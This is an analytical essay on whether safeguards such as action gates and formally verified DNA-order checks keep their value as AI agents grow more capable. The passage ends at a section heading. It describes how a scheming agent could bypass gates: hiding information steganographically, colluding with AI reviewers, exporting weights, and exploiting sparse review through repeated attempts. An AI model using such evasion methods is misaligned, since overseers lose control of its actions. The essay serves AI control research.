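# Whether cost-raising AI safeguards matter only within a capability window

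## What a cost-raising safeguard is and what the window claim says

AI agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. They run code, send payments, place orders and move files, often without a person checking each step. Many of the safeguards that organisations put around their agents make harmful actions slower, more expensive or easier to notice, but still possible. A bank's approval rule for large transfers works the same way. A determined fraudster can still get the money out, but he has to forge more documents and answer more questions.

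AI safety researchers disagree about how much cost-raising safeguards are worth as AI grows more capable. Some argue that they matter only within a limited range of capability, because weak systems could not cause a catastrophe anyway and very strong ones would get past the safeguards. Others accept that limit but argue that delaying harm from the first very useful systems determines what comes after those systems.

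### Gates, bypasses and barriers

An action gate is a check that an AI agent's proposed high-consequence action must pass before it takes effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for governing high-risk AI actions, explains why the check comes so late. An agent turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into calls to software tools, and those calls into one concrete operation. That operation can differ a good deal from the original request, and the conditions for allowing it can change along the way, so approving the request does not mean approving the operation.

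The most mechanical kind of gate is a function, which *Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes as authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L), where T is the tool call, P a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π the written policy. D is a decision to allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs always give the same decision, no AI model helps compute it, and an expired record or a missing policy produces a denial. Other designs use more context. *AIRGuard* (2026) describes a guard between an agent and its tools that also considers the agent's task, what it has done so far and where its information came from. Under this design, a document may inform the agent's reasoning, but its content alone cannot justify an action that goes beyond the task.

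Suppose a research company runs a capable agent to help with its biology and machine-learning work. Nobody has verified what the agent is really aiming at. The company knows that its work is good, and little more. The agent may read, plan and write code freely, but three kinds of action must pass a gate:

- payments above a set size
- orders for synthetic DNA
- exports of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow whoever holds them to run it.

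An agent that meant harm could use money to buy help and equipment, DNA as a step towards a biological weapon, and exported weights to run a copy of the model where the company cannot see it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give weights leaving the server as an example of an outcome a developer might have to rule out.

Bypassing a gate means achieving the effect that the gate exists to prevent. If the company's reviewers approve a dangerous DNA order because it looks harmless, that is a bypass, even if every part of the gate worked as designed. *Before the Tool Call* lists "non-bypassability" among the properties of a gate, but in a narrower sense, meaning that the tool call cannot run unless the decision is "allow". A gate with that property can still fail to prevent the harm, because the decision to allow the call may be wrong.

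A cost-raising safeguard can still be bypassed, but doing so takes more time, skill or resources, or carries a higher risk of detection. At the research company, a waiting period on large payments delays the agent. When an expert reviews DNA orders, an agent needs more skill to mislead the reviewer. A signed log makes it more likely that someone will later work out what happened.

An absolute barrier would rule the effect out for every agent, however capable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) comes closest to claiming such a barrier. It describes a "Command Gate" with a fixed list of permitted action types and a fixed rule for allowing or denying each proposed action. Its theorem states that, if the implementation is correct, no sequence of outputs from the language model can trigger an action that is off the list or that the rule denies. Clever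 or persuasive text cannot change the rule's decision, because the rule sits outside the model. This is a real guarantee, but it covers actions rather than their effects, and it depends on a correct implementation. Guaranteed safe AI has a similar but broader aim, and checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison, and more static defences to the bars of the cells. Boxing, which limits an AI's physical and informational access to the outside world, relies heavily on static defences. The company's gate uses some of both, with a fixed rule that certain actions must stop for inspection and a person or system that inspects them.

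### The agents in question

Early transformative AI means the first systems that could radically speed up research or the economy. They would be roughly human-level and well short of superintelligence. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a closely related term, "transformatively useful AI", for systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later AI. It suggests that they would probably do so by greatly speeding up research and development, perhaps thirtyfold.

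A strongly superhuman agent is a system that pursues goals by acting and is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning against defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Breadth matters as well as skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence as the hardest to align or control. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it would lack generality.

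An AI system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Misalignment can be innocent, as when a system trained to please its users tells them what they want to hear. Scheming, a narrower and more worrying case, is the deliberate, concealed pursuit of aims the developers would reject. A scheming agent at the research company might do excellent work for a year and place its harmful order only when it expected to succeed.

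The control agenda aims to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe even if they are misaligned and try to subvert safeguards. Redwood Research compares this to how a security-minded company plans for some employees being compromised, since it cannot make sure that none are. Google DeepMind adopted a version of the approach in June 2026, when Shah and Flynn (2026) announced its plan for securing internal systems against "increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned AI". Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) described the plan as treating agents less like software tools and more like potential insider threats. The assumption that an agent might work against the company is a precaution for security planning, not a finding about any particular model.

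### The argument in steps

The window claim runs as follows:

1. For every real gate there is some bypass, at some cost.
2. A capable enough agent can easily pay that cost.
3. So the gate does not change what that agent achieves.
4. Agents below some level of capability could not cause a catastrophe even without the gate.
5. So the gate matters only for agents in between.

The capability window is the range of AI capability in which a given safeguard changes whether a catastrophe happens. It begins where a system first becomes dangerous without the safeguard and ends where the safeguard no longer stops the system.

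Step 4 is the least controversial. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments developers could give for a system's safety into four kinds, and expect developers to move through them as AI grows more powerful. Developers can begin with inability, meaning the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Once that is no longer true, they need control, meaning the system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it. The third kind is trustworthiness, meaning the system could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended, and the fourth is deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers. The lower edge of the window is the point where the inability argument stops holding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety arguments will rest on inability, and that this will stop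 working if capabilities keep accelerating.

"Matters" has to mean "matters for catastrophe" here. Clymer and colleagues use "catastrophe" for large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An agent far below the window's lower edge can still pay the wrong supplier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions early incidents in which agents took harmful, irreversible actions that users had not anticipated. The research company therefore has good reasons to gate its payments whether or not the window claim is true.

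Redwood Research defines thresholds that help locate the window's upper edge. An AI is "very dangerous" if, without countermeasures, it could cause an existential catastrophe. It is "uncontrollable" if it is so good at evading safeguards, or sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is infeasible. A third threshold, "transformatively useful", could in principle fall anywhere relative to these two. The window lies between "very dangerous" and "uncontrollable", and it matters in practice mainly if useful systems arrive inside it. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the zone where AI is useful enough to help with safety but still unable to disempower humanity. He adds that better countermeasures would widen this zone, so the upper edge depends on both the AI and its safeguards.

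Describing the window as having edges also simplifies capability by treating it as a single scale. An agent that is mediocre at biology but extraordinary at persuasion could get past the company's gate on DNA orders long before its general ability suggested any danger.

Most of the difficulty is in getting from step 2 to step 3. The usual reason for believing step 2 is what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, which are plans that humans could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while the AI carries them out. Reviewers cannot reject a plan as harmful if they cannot recognise the harm. But an agent that can bear a cost may still be affected by it. If a gate delays the agent's plan by a week, the company might switch the agent off during that week for some unrelated reason. Step 3 follows only if "easily" means that the cost is too small to alter the agent's choice, timing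 or chance of success.

Let P₀(c) be the probability that an agent of capability c causes a catastrophe with no gate in place, and P₁(c) the probability with the gate. The gate's effect is P₀(c) − P₁(c). Below the lower edge, both probabilities are close to zero, so the gate has almost no effect. Step 3 amounts to the claim that the two probabilities are equal for large c.

A safeguard can fall short of any sensible safety standard well before it stops having any effect. Suppose a gate cuts the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but such a gate would be far too weak as a means of control, given that Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable threshold. It would still prevent one catastrophe in six. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a hypothetical boundary beyond which a control arrangement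 is inadequate, without putting a number on it, and points out that crossing it would reveal a deficiency but would not show that catastrophe follows. Step 3 therefore requires that the safeguard no longer does anything, not just that it is no longer good enough.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say a safeguard matters only within a window can mean at least three things, and they often shift between them.

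On the no-effect reading, which takes step 3 literally, the gate makes no difference above the upper edge. This is a very strong claim, because it would be refuted by one well-supported case in which a barrier changes what a strongly superhuman agent does or how likely it is to succeed. No such agent is available to test, so the relevant evidence is indirect. It concerns whether some limits bind at any level of intelligence, and whether a higher cost can still change the choice of an agent that is able to bear it.

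On the gradual reading, the window has no sharp upper edge. The gate's effect shrinks as capability grows and may never reach zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the reliability of safeguards may decline gradually rather than abruptly. Carlsmith thinks that making it harder for a superintelligence to go rogue can still matter to its incentives, even when nobody can close off every option. The most directly relevant measurements are of how often oversight succeeds as the capability gap widens between the overseer and the system it oversees. If success fell off very steeply, the gradual reading would differ little in practice from the no-effect reading.

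P₀(c) − P₁(c) is calculated for one agent at a time, but the decisive-window reading concerns a sequence of agents, where what happens with the early ones may change the danger from the later ones. Suppose the research company's gate holds for eighteen months, and the company then replaces the agent with a successor that the gate cannot stop. The gate may still have been decisive if the company used those months to learn how to build a successor that does not need stopping. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he writes that reliance on restricting an AI's options should be temporary, with early success helping to develop a mature science of shaping what AI systems want. Three kinds of finding are relevant: how much useful work AI can do while safeguards hold, how much of the total danger comes from later systems, and whether failed bypass attempts give a warning that people act on. The decisive-window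 reading is compatible with either of the other readings because it does not depend on how a gate's effect fades above the window.

The two camps disagree mainly about this last reading. The critics, whose standard text is *The Case Against AI Control Research*, hold that most of the danger comes from AI stronger than the early systems that control research addresses. The defenders include Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. Redwood grants that its approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful AI. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) predicts that control will become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI, but calls control a necessary second line of defence for models at or moderately above human level. Both sides therefore accept some upper edge to the window, though not always a sharp one. Buck Shlegeris, one of the control agenda's main proponents, wrote in reply to *The Case Against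 AI Control Research* that control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, "whatever that means".

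## Why a formally verified gate can still be bypassed

The first step of the window claim is that every real gate can be bypassed with enough resources. A gate that rests on mathematical proof is the best candidate for an exception, because a proof covers every case, including those that testers didn't think to try.

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs. It starts from a complete set of rules and deduces that a system meets a stated requirement. Guaranteed safe AI applies this to AI systems and their outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three components:

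- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes in the model's terms which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the model.

### One DNA order through the gate

Suppose the research company rebuilds its gate on DNA orders along these lines. The agent submits the sequence of a piece of synthetic DNA it wants for an experiment.

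The company first needs a world model that connects sequences to consequences. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sketches one in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model would pair every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and work out how each pair interacts within a tiny patch of cell membrane. The specification would then forbid any sequence with a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. The verifier looks for a proof that the submitted sequence meets this specification. In some versions, the agent must supply the proof and the gate only checks it. The order goes through if there is a valid proof, and otherwise the gate refuses it, even if the sequence is harmless.

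Two further parts operate after approval. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. A mismatch suggests that the model is wrong somewhere, and the system then hands over to a simpler, more cautious fallback controller. At the company, the fallback might stop the synthesiser and make only sequences that people had approved earlier. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the fallback could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the advanced AI is safe indefinitely. This suits an electricity grid, where a backup can correct a bad setting, better than a DNA order, where no controller can recover a dangerous sample once someone has taken it away.

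The certificate for the order therefore proves only that, according to this model of cell entry, no protein in this sequence lets a virus into a human cell. Certificates can also be weaker than a yes or no. Some prove an upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a temperature exceeds a limit. Others give only an estimate that approaches a true bound as the computation runs longer.

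Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proven safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an illustrative ε of 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. ε also has to allow for an agent that searches for the model's mistakes, because such an agent could look first for an error that random orders would almost never hit.

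### The claim that a proof binds any intelligence

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for relying on proof because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. It proposes DNA synthesisers that will not operate without a proof of safety, and similar requirements for drones, data-centre chips and the factories that make those chips.

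Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is mechanical, since each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. They point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. The company could therefore let an untrusted agent write both the solution and the proof, without anyone at the company needing to understand the proof, as long as the agent does not write the checker.

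More capable agents usually get past gates more easily, but a correct proof checker is an exception. A human reviewer may accept a bad argument if it is clever enough, whereas the checker will reject any attempted proof of a false theorem, however capable the agent that wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, and that a powerful AI may well find it. This is reasonable for a digital computer, because in principle someone could examine every state, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a proof short enough to use. For a DNA order, the argument also needs a formal description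 of the biology, and the proof will be only as reliable as that description.

### Where the guarantee ends

Harm can still happen when a certificate is valid, most simply because the world model leaves out an effect. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, which is a demanding condition. The company's model covers only entry into human cells, so a sequence that caused harm by another route would pass even though the proof was correct.

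The specification can also fail to capture what people meant. The company wants to prevent harm, but "harm" has no agreed formal definition, so its engineers use a measurable proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies may match human judgement well in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises against them. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". A strong planner makes the problem worse because it can search far more widely for cases where the proxy differs from what people meant.

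Some actions also bypass the gate because they never reach it. The company's proof covers orders that go through its own system, but not DNA from a supplier without such a gate or an order that a staff member places separately. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting every sensitive device with provable rules and setting global industry standards for the hardware. Their guarantee therefore depends on worldwide adoption, which a mathematical proof cannot ensure.

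The gate can fail even on the orders it receives, because a proof about its software assumes that the chip executes the software correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a flaw hidden in a chip during manufacture can undo its security properties, and that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. They propose sensors that detect tampering and chips that erase their secret keys when it occurs. But they list provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems, and they say that some components of their plan do not yet exist.

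A formally verified gate still depends on people to write the specification, maintain the machines and decide when the rules should change. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want to avoid giving small groups the power to cause a catastrophe. They suggest formal rules for changing the rules, such as a fixed voting procedure. This would stop one compromised employee from rewriting the gate, but an AI that could influence enough voters could still get it changed.

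### Overapproximation and unique answers

Defenders of the approach can narrow some of these gaps, most importantly through sound overapproximation. A model overapproximates when it allows for everything that could really happen, plus some things that could not. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be true without being exact, and it is enough if the danger starts at 50.

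The same idea makes the DNA model more feasible. The company only has to rule out entry into human cells, not predict how ill a virus would make someone, and it can refuse every sequence for which it cannot rule this out. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Similarly, the model can include a set of things a scientist might do, rather than a prediction of what the scientist will do, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

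Overapproximation removes the need for exact prediction and for complete data about the starting conditions, but it does not establish that the set of possibilities is wide enough. If a real effect falls outside that set, the model is unsound and the certificate no longer guarantees safety. Widening the set reduces that danger but makes the gate refuse more harmless orders. If the model allowed for every conceivable action by the laboratory's staff, the gate might approve almost nothing.

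Ammann's second proposal addresses steganography, in which an agent hides information inside an acceptable answer. Suppose 1,024 different sequences all meet the company's specification. The agent's choice among them can carry up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and nobody checking the specification would notice. Ammann would also require proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or decline, so its influence through that exchange would be at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept an upper limit on the information in the choice.

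This is difficult for DNA, for example, because the genetic code is redundant and a great many sequences produce the same protein. The company would have to define the task so that only one of them qualified, for instance by asking for the first in alphabetical order that meets the specification. Proving that no earlier sequence meets it could be harder than finding one that does.

A uniqueness proof stops the agent from choosing among acceptable answers, but if the specification is faulty, the one acceptable answer may still be harmful. The agent can also convey up to one bit per question, or up to a thousand bits over a thousand questions. One commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that the time or energy an AI spends on an answer could carry information too. Another doubted that much economically valuable work allows proofs of both soundness and uniqueness.

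### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal models differ too much from the physical world to provide strong guarantees against the most important AI threats. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the code would not cause the lander's software to fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer's transistors would work. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave roughly 80 per cent of that risk.

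He thinks DNA is even harder. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell.

The first commenter under Dickson's post objected that nobody had proposed this, and that the actual proposals dealt with narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain pathogens. That is only partly fair, because Dickson was also responding to a more ambitious aim in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which was to prove that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a set bound. Ammann's cell-entry check answers him better, because it replaces precise prediction with a cautious test. But she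 concedes that the wider system she would build around it is too hard for current capabilities.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, reaches a similar conclusion from how verification works in practice. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that every formal method has trouble with the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. If a proof relies on a world model, the problem remains and the proof has, in his view, "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He said that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He would rather researchers worked directly on the threats.

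Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of permitted sequences from, say, a biosafety board, and had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. The proof would show only that a rogue AI could not make the synthesiser produce anything not on the list. Proving that is a much more realistic engineering task, and it avoids the objection about microbiology. But the proof then no longer covers the biological judgement, which goes back to the board. The company's scientists would need the board's approval for every new sequence, and much of a research agent's purpose is to come up with new sequences.

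Ammann's general reply to both critics is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people inspect them. Moving the problem into a formal model is worthwhile if that makes it easier to examine. It often does for software, because engineers can write down most of what matters. For biology and human behaviour, the critics have the stronger argument so far.

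Hatfield-Dodds also objected that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not require this, since the gate checks what the AI proposes and not how it arrived at the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt about "tool AI", meaning AI that answers questions but takes no actions, is harder to answer. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, and a gate offers no protection if they don't connect the system to it.

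A commenter on Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, adds that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that verification is feasible, but broad dangers from advanced AI when they argue that it is necessary. The commenter also asks why anyone with a real guarantee would need a runtime monitor. The monitor is useful because the guarantee is conditional. It holds only while the model fits the world, and the monitor checks for signs that the model no longer does.

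Dickson's last argument is that AI able to do modelling and specification, which he thinks is the harder work, may arrive too late. He does expect AI to help with finding proofs. Ammann expects narrower AI assistants to help human experts write the models. As evidence of progress, she cites a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving. That gain is impressive, but it is in finding proofs, which Dickson already expected AI to speed up.

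### What ARIA's programme had produced by late 2026

The same comment called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The most direct attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the original aim, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in applications such as balancing electricity grids.

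A year later, ARIA abandoned a planned phase of machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

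Ammann later replaced him, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which weakens any guarantee that depends on every supplier having a gate.

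By then ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. In August 2026 ARIA was still inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page and expected to support only a small number. The programme runs until the end of 2027. These accounts describe plans, funding and work in progress, and none reports a finished gate for DNA orders or any other physical process.

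Their best evidence is HACMS, an older programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which showed that formally verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This supports the claim that proof can close off important routes into software. But HACMS did not test a gate against an agent more capable than the testers, or test a proof about the effects of an approved action outside the computer.

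### The upper edge that Ammann accepts

Ammann aims the approach at systems within a limited range of capability. They are more capable than those that could greatly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but they could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Systems in this range might manipulate people, copy themselves out of a company's control or carry out research on their own. She notes that the control agenda targets a similar level and is also meant to get useful work from untrusted AI.

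The upper limit exists because the gate relies on a world model. An agent that understands physics missing from the model may find an action that is safe according to the model but harmful in reality. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raising the same worry, that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. They think the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, and a specification could require the system to stay within those domains. They also argue that an AI must predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. But the agent might have that model before the people who run the gate do. In biology, it could bypass the gate without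 new physics if it knew more than the company about how proteins behave. The upper edge of the capability window for the DNA gate may therefore lie well below the one Ammann gives for the approach as a whole.

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim still holds as a claim about theorems. No agent can produce a valid proof of something false, so if the checker and the hardware work, no amount of capability lets an agent bypass the gate with a false proof. The first step of the window claim also holds, because the other routes remain. Proof changes the kind of obstacle an agent faces. The agent may need another supplier, physical access to the machine, influence over the staff or knowledge of biology that the company lacks. Greater intelligence helps directly with the last two. How much it helps with the others depends on what the company has connected the agent to.

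## How a gate's effect shrinks as capability grows

Every way around a gate uses some of an agent's resources. The second step of the window claim is that a capable enough agent can easily spare them. This leaves open how capable the agent must be and how soon AI systems will reach that level. Simple arithmetic helps with both questions. Any probability, cost or delay given below without a source is made up for illustration.

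### Work factor

Security engineers compare the effort needed to get past a safeguard, which they call the work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explain the idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds (an invented rate) would need 53 days without a break to try them all. A computer trying a million per second, the paper's example of a well-equipped attacker, would need less than half a second. A password that is adequate against a person typing guesses can therefore be nearly useless against a computer. With AI agents, each new model can change which kind of attacker the company faces.

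Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Nobody can calculate a work factor for many computer safeguards, because an attacker cannot defeat them by trying every possibility in turn. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a mistake in the implementation, and the time that takes is very hard to estimate. Similarly, nobody knows how much work an agent would need to get around the formally verified gate on DNA orders by finding a gap in the biology or a supplier without a gate.

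### Detection and response

Another rule from security engineering is that a barrier suffices if the time it holds (B) is longer than the time until someone notices the attempt (D) plus the time needed to stop it (R), or B > D + R. A safe that resists a drill for 30 minutes is good enough if the alarm sounds after one minute and guards arrive 15 minutes later, but not if the guards take an hour.

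Suppose an agent at the research company would need 72 hours to bypass the payment gate. Someone reads the log once a day, and the company needs six hours to shut the agent off, so D + R is at most 30 hours and the gate is enough. A more capable successor might need only ten hours, so the same gate would no longer be enough. The company could make the gate ten times harder to bypass, or it could read the log every hour, which would bring D + R down to at most seven hours.

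Greater capability can affect both sides of the inequality. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This speed shortens B even if the bypass is just as difficult. On the other side, Carlsmith describes an oversight process that quickly flags a problem at night, when no human can review it until morning. An agent that can fit its harmful actions into a short period may finish before anyone responds.

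Detection may also fail completely. Saltzer and Schroeder compare computer records with a flimsy filing cabinet that has an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which its owner will notice. In a computer, a clever attacker can often undo the damage and alter the records. If the company never notices the attempt, D has no limit, and a barrier that only delays the attacker will not be enough.

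Greater skill helps an agent less with some obstacles than with others. A compulsory two-day wait on payments delays every agent that goes through it by two days, though a very capable agent might avoid the wait or be better at keeping reviewers from getting suspicious during it.

### Several layers

Organisations often use several safeguards together. Suppose an agent has to beat five safeguards and beats each one independently with probability p. Its chance of beating all five is p⁵, which is 0.24 per cent when p = 0.3, 59 per cent when p = 0.9, and 95 per cent when p = 0.99.

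Layers therefore work very well against an agent that finds each one difficult, but add much less against an agent that finds each one easy. At p = 0.3, one layer stops 70 per cent of attempts and five stop 99.76 per cent. At p = 0.99, five layers stop only about 5 per cent.

These figures are too optimistic for most real systems because their layers share weaknesses. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend safeguards that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. Five layers lose this advantage if they all rely on the same log or administrator. Suppose each layer still fails 30 per cent of the time, but in one case out of twenty a shared weakness defeats all five at once. The chance of getting through rises from 0.24 per cent to about 5.1 per cent, 21 times higher. Adding more layers with the same weakness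 cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

The layers' failures are also unlikely to be independent, because the same agent attacks every layer. A very persuasive agent has a better chance against every layer that relies on a person's judgement. AI reviewers may share the faults of the agent they review, especially if they are copies of it. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dicey" to rely on such untrusted reviewers against a superintelligence, since they might collude with it.

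### Repeated attempts and partial review

An agent may get more than one try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and with probability d the company catches the agent and ends its attempts for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent tries again. Its chance of eventual success, E, then satisfies

E = s + (1 − s − d)E,

because an uneventful attempt leaves the agent where it started. Solving for E gives s/(s + d).

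An agent with s = 0.01 and d = 0.2 eventually succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and a more capable one with s = 0.3 and d = 0.05 about 86 per cent. If both agents would certainly have caused a catastrophe without the gate, the gate's effect, P₀ − P₁, falls from 95 percentage points to 14. Greater skill at bypassing accounts for most of this fall, since raising s alone would increase the first agent's chance of success to 60 per cent, while lowering d alone would increase it to 17 per cent.

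The result depends only on the ratio of s to d, so doubling the chance of catching the agent helps as much as halving its chance of success. If d is zero, an agent that can keep trying will eventually get through even a gate that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts.

The formula holds only if s and d stay the same from one attempt to the next. An agent may learn from a failure, and a company that notices an attempt may repair the gate. The formula also assumes that the agent keeps trying regardless of the risk. A scheming agent that expects to be shut off might make only one attempt, in which case its chance of success is s.

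The value of d depends partly on what share of actions the company reviews. Carlsmith gives the example of an overseer that checks one action in a thousand because checking is expensive. If the agent needs only five bad actions to succeed, the chance that all five escape review is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 per cent. Reviewing half of all actions would reduce this to about 3 per cent but require 500 times as many reviews. The value of d also depends on how many bad actions the agent needs. If it needed 1,000, the chance that all of them would escape a one-in-a-thousand review would be 37 per cent, so an agent that can do the same harm in fewer steps is harder to catch.

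An action gate avoids this sampling problem because it checks every action it covers. The company can check every DNA order, because these are rare, but not every line of code the agent writes. Carlsmith thinks that trustworthy AI reviewers at least as good as humans would help a great deal, because they would be cheaper and faster, and that computing power would then often be the main constraint.

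### From extra cost to extra months

Suppose the capability that pays for a bypass doubles every T months. If the company multiplies the cost of the bypass by k, AI systems need log₂(k) more doublings before they can pay it. The company has therefore bought

T · log₂(k) months.

With k = 10 and T = 4, this is about 13 months.

Because of the logarithm, each additional year is more expensive than the last. When T is 4, a year contains three doublings, so the company must multiply the cost by 8 for one year of delay, by 64 for two years, and by 512 for three.

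The best available figures for T come from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR tests agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each agent's chance of success against human completion time and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

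In version 1.1 of its estimates, published in January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar measurements for cybersecurity tasks, but at 80 per cent reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

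METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cost gives a delay of about 12 months.

The table shows the months gained at three doubling times. A doubling time of seven months is close to METR's figure since 2019, and three months is close to its figure since 2024.

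| Cost of bypass multiplied by | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| 40 | 37 | 21 | 16 |
| 100 | 47 | 27 | 20 |

### How reliable the longest measurements are

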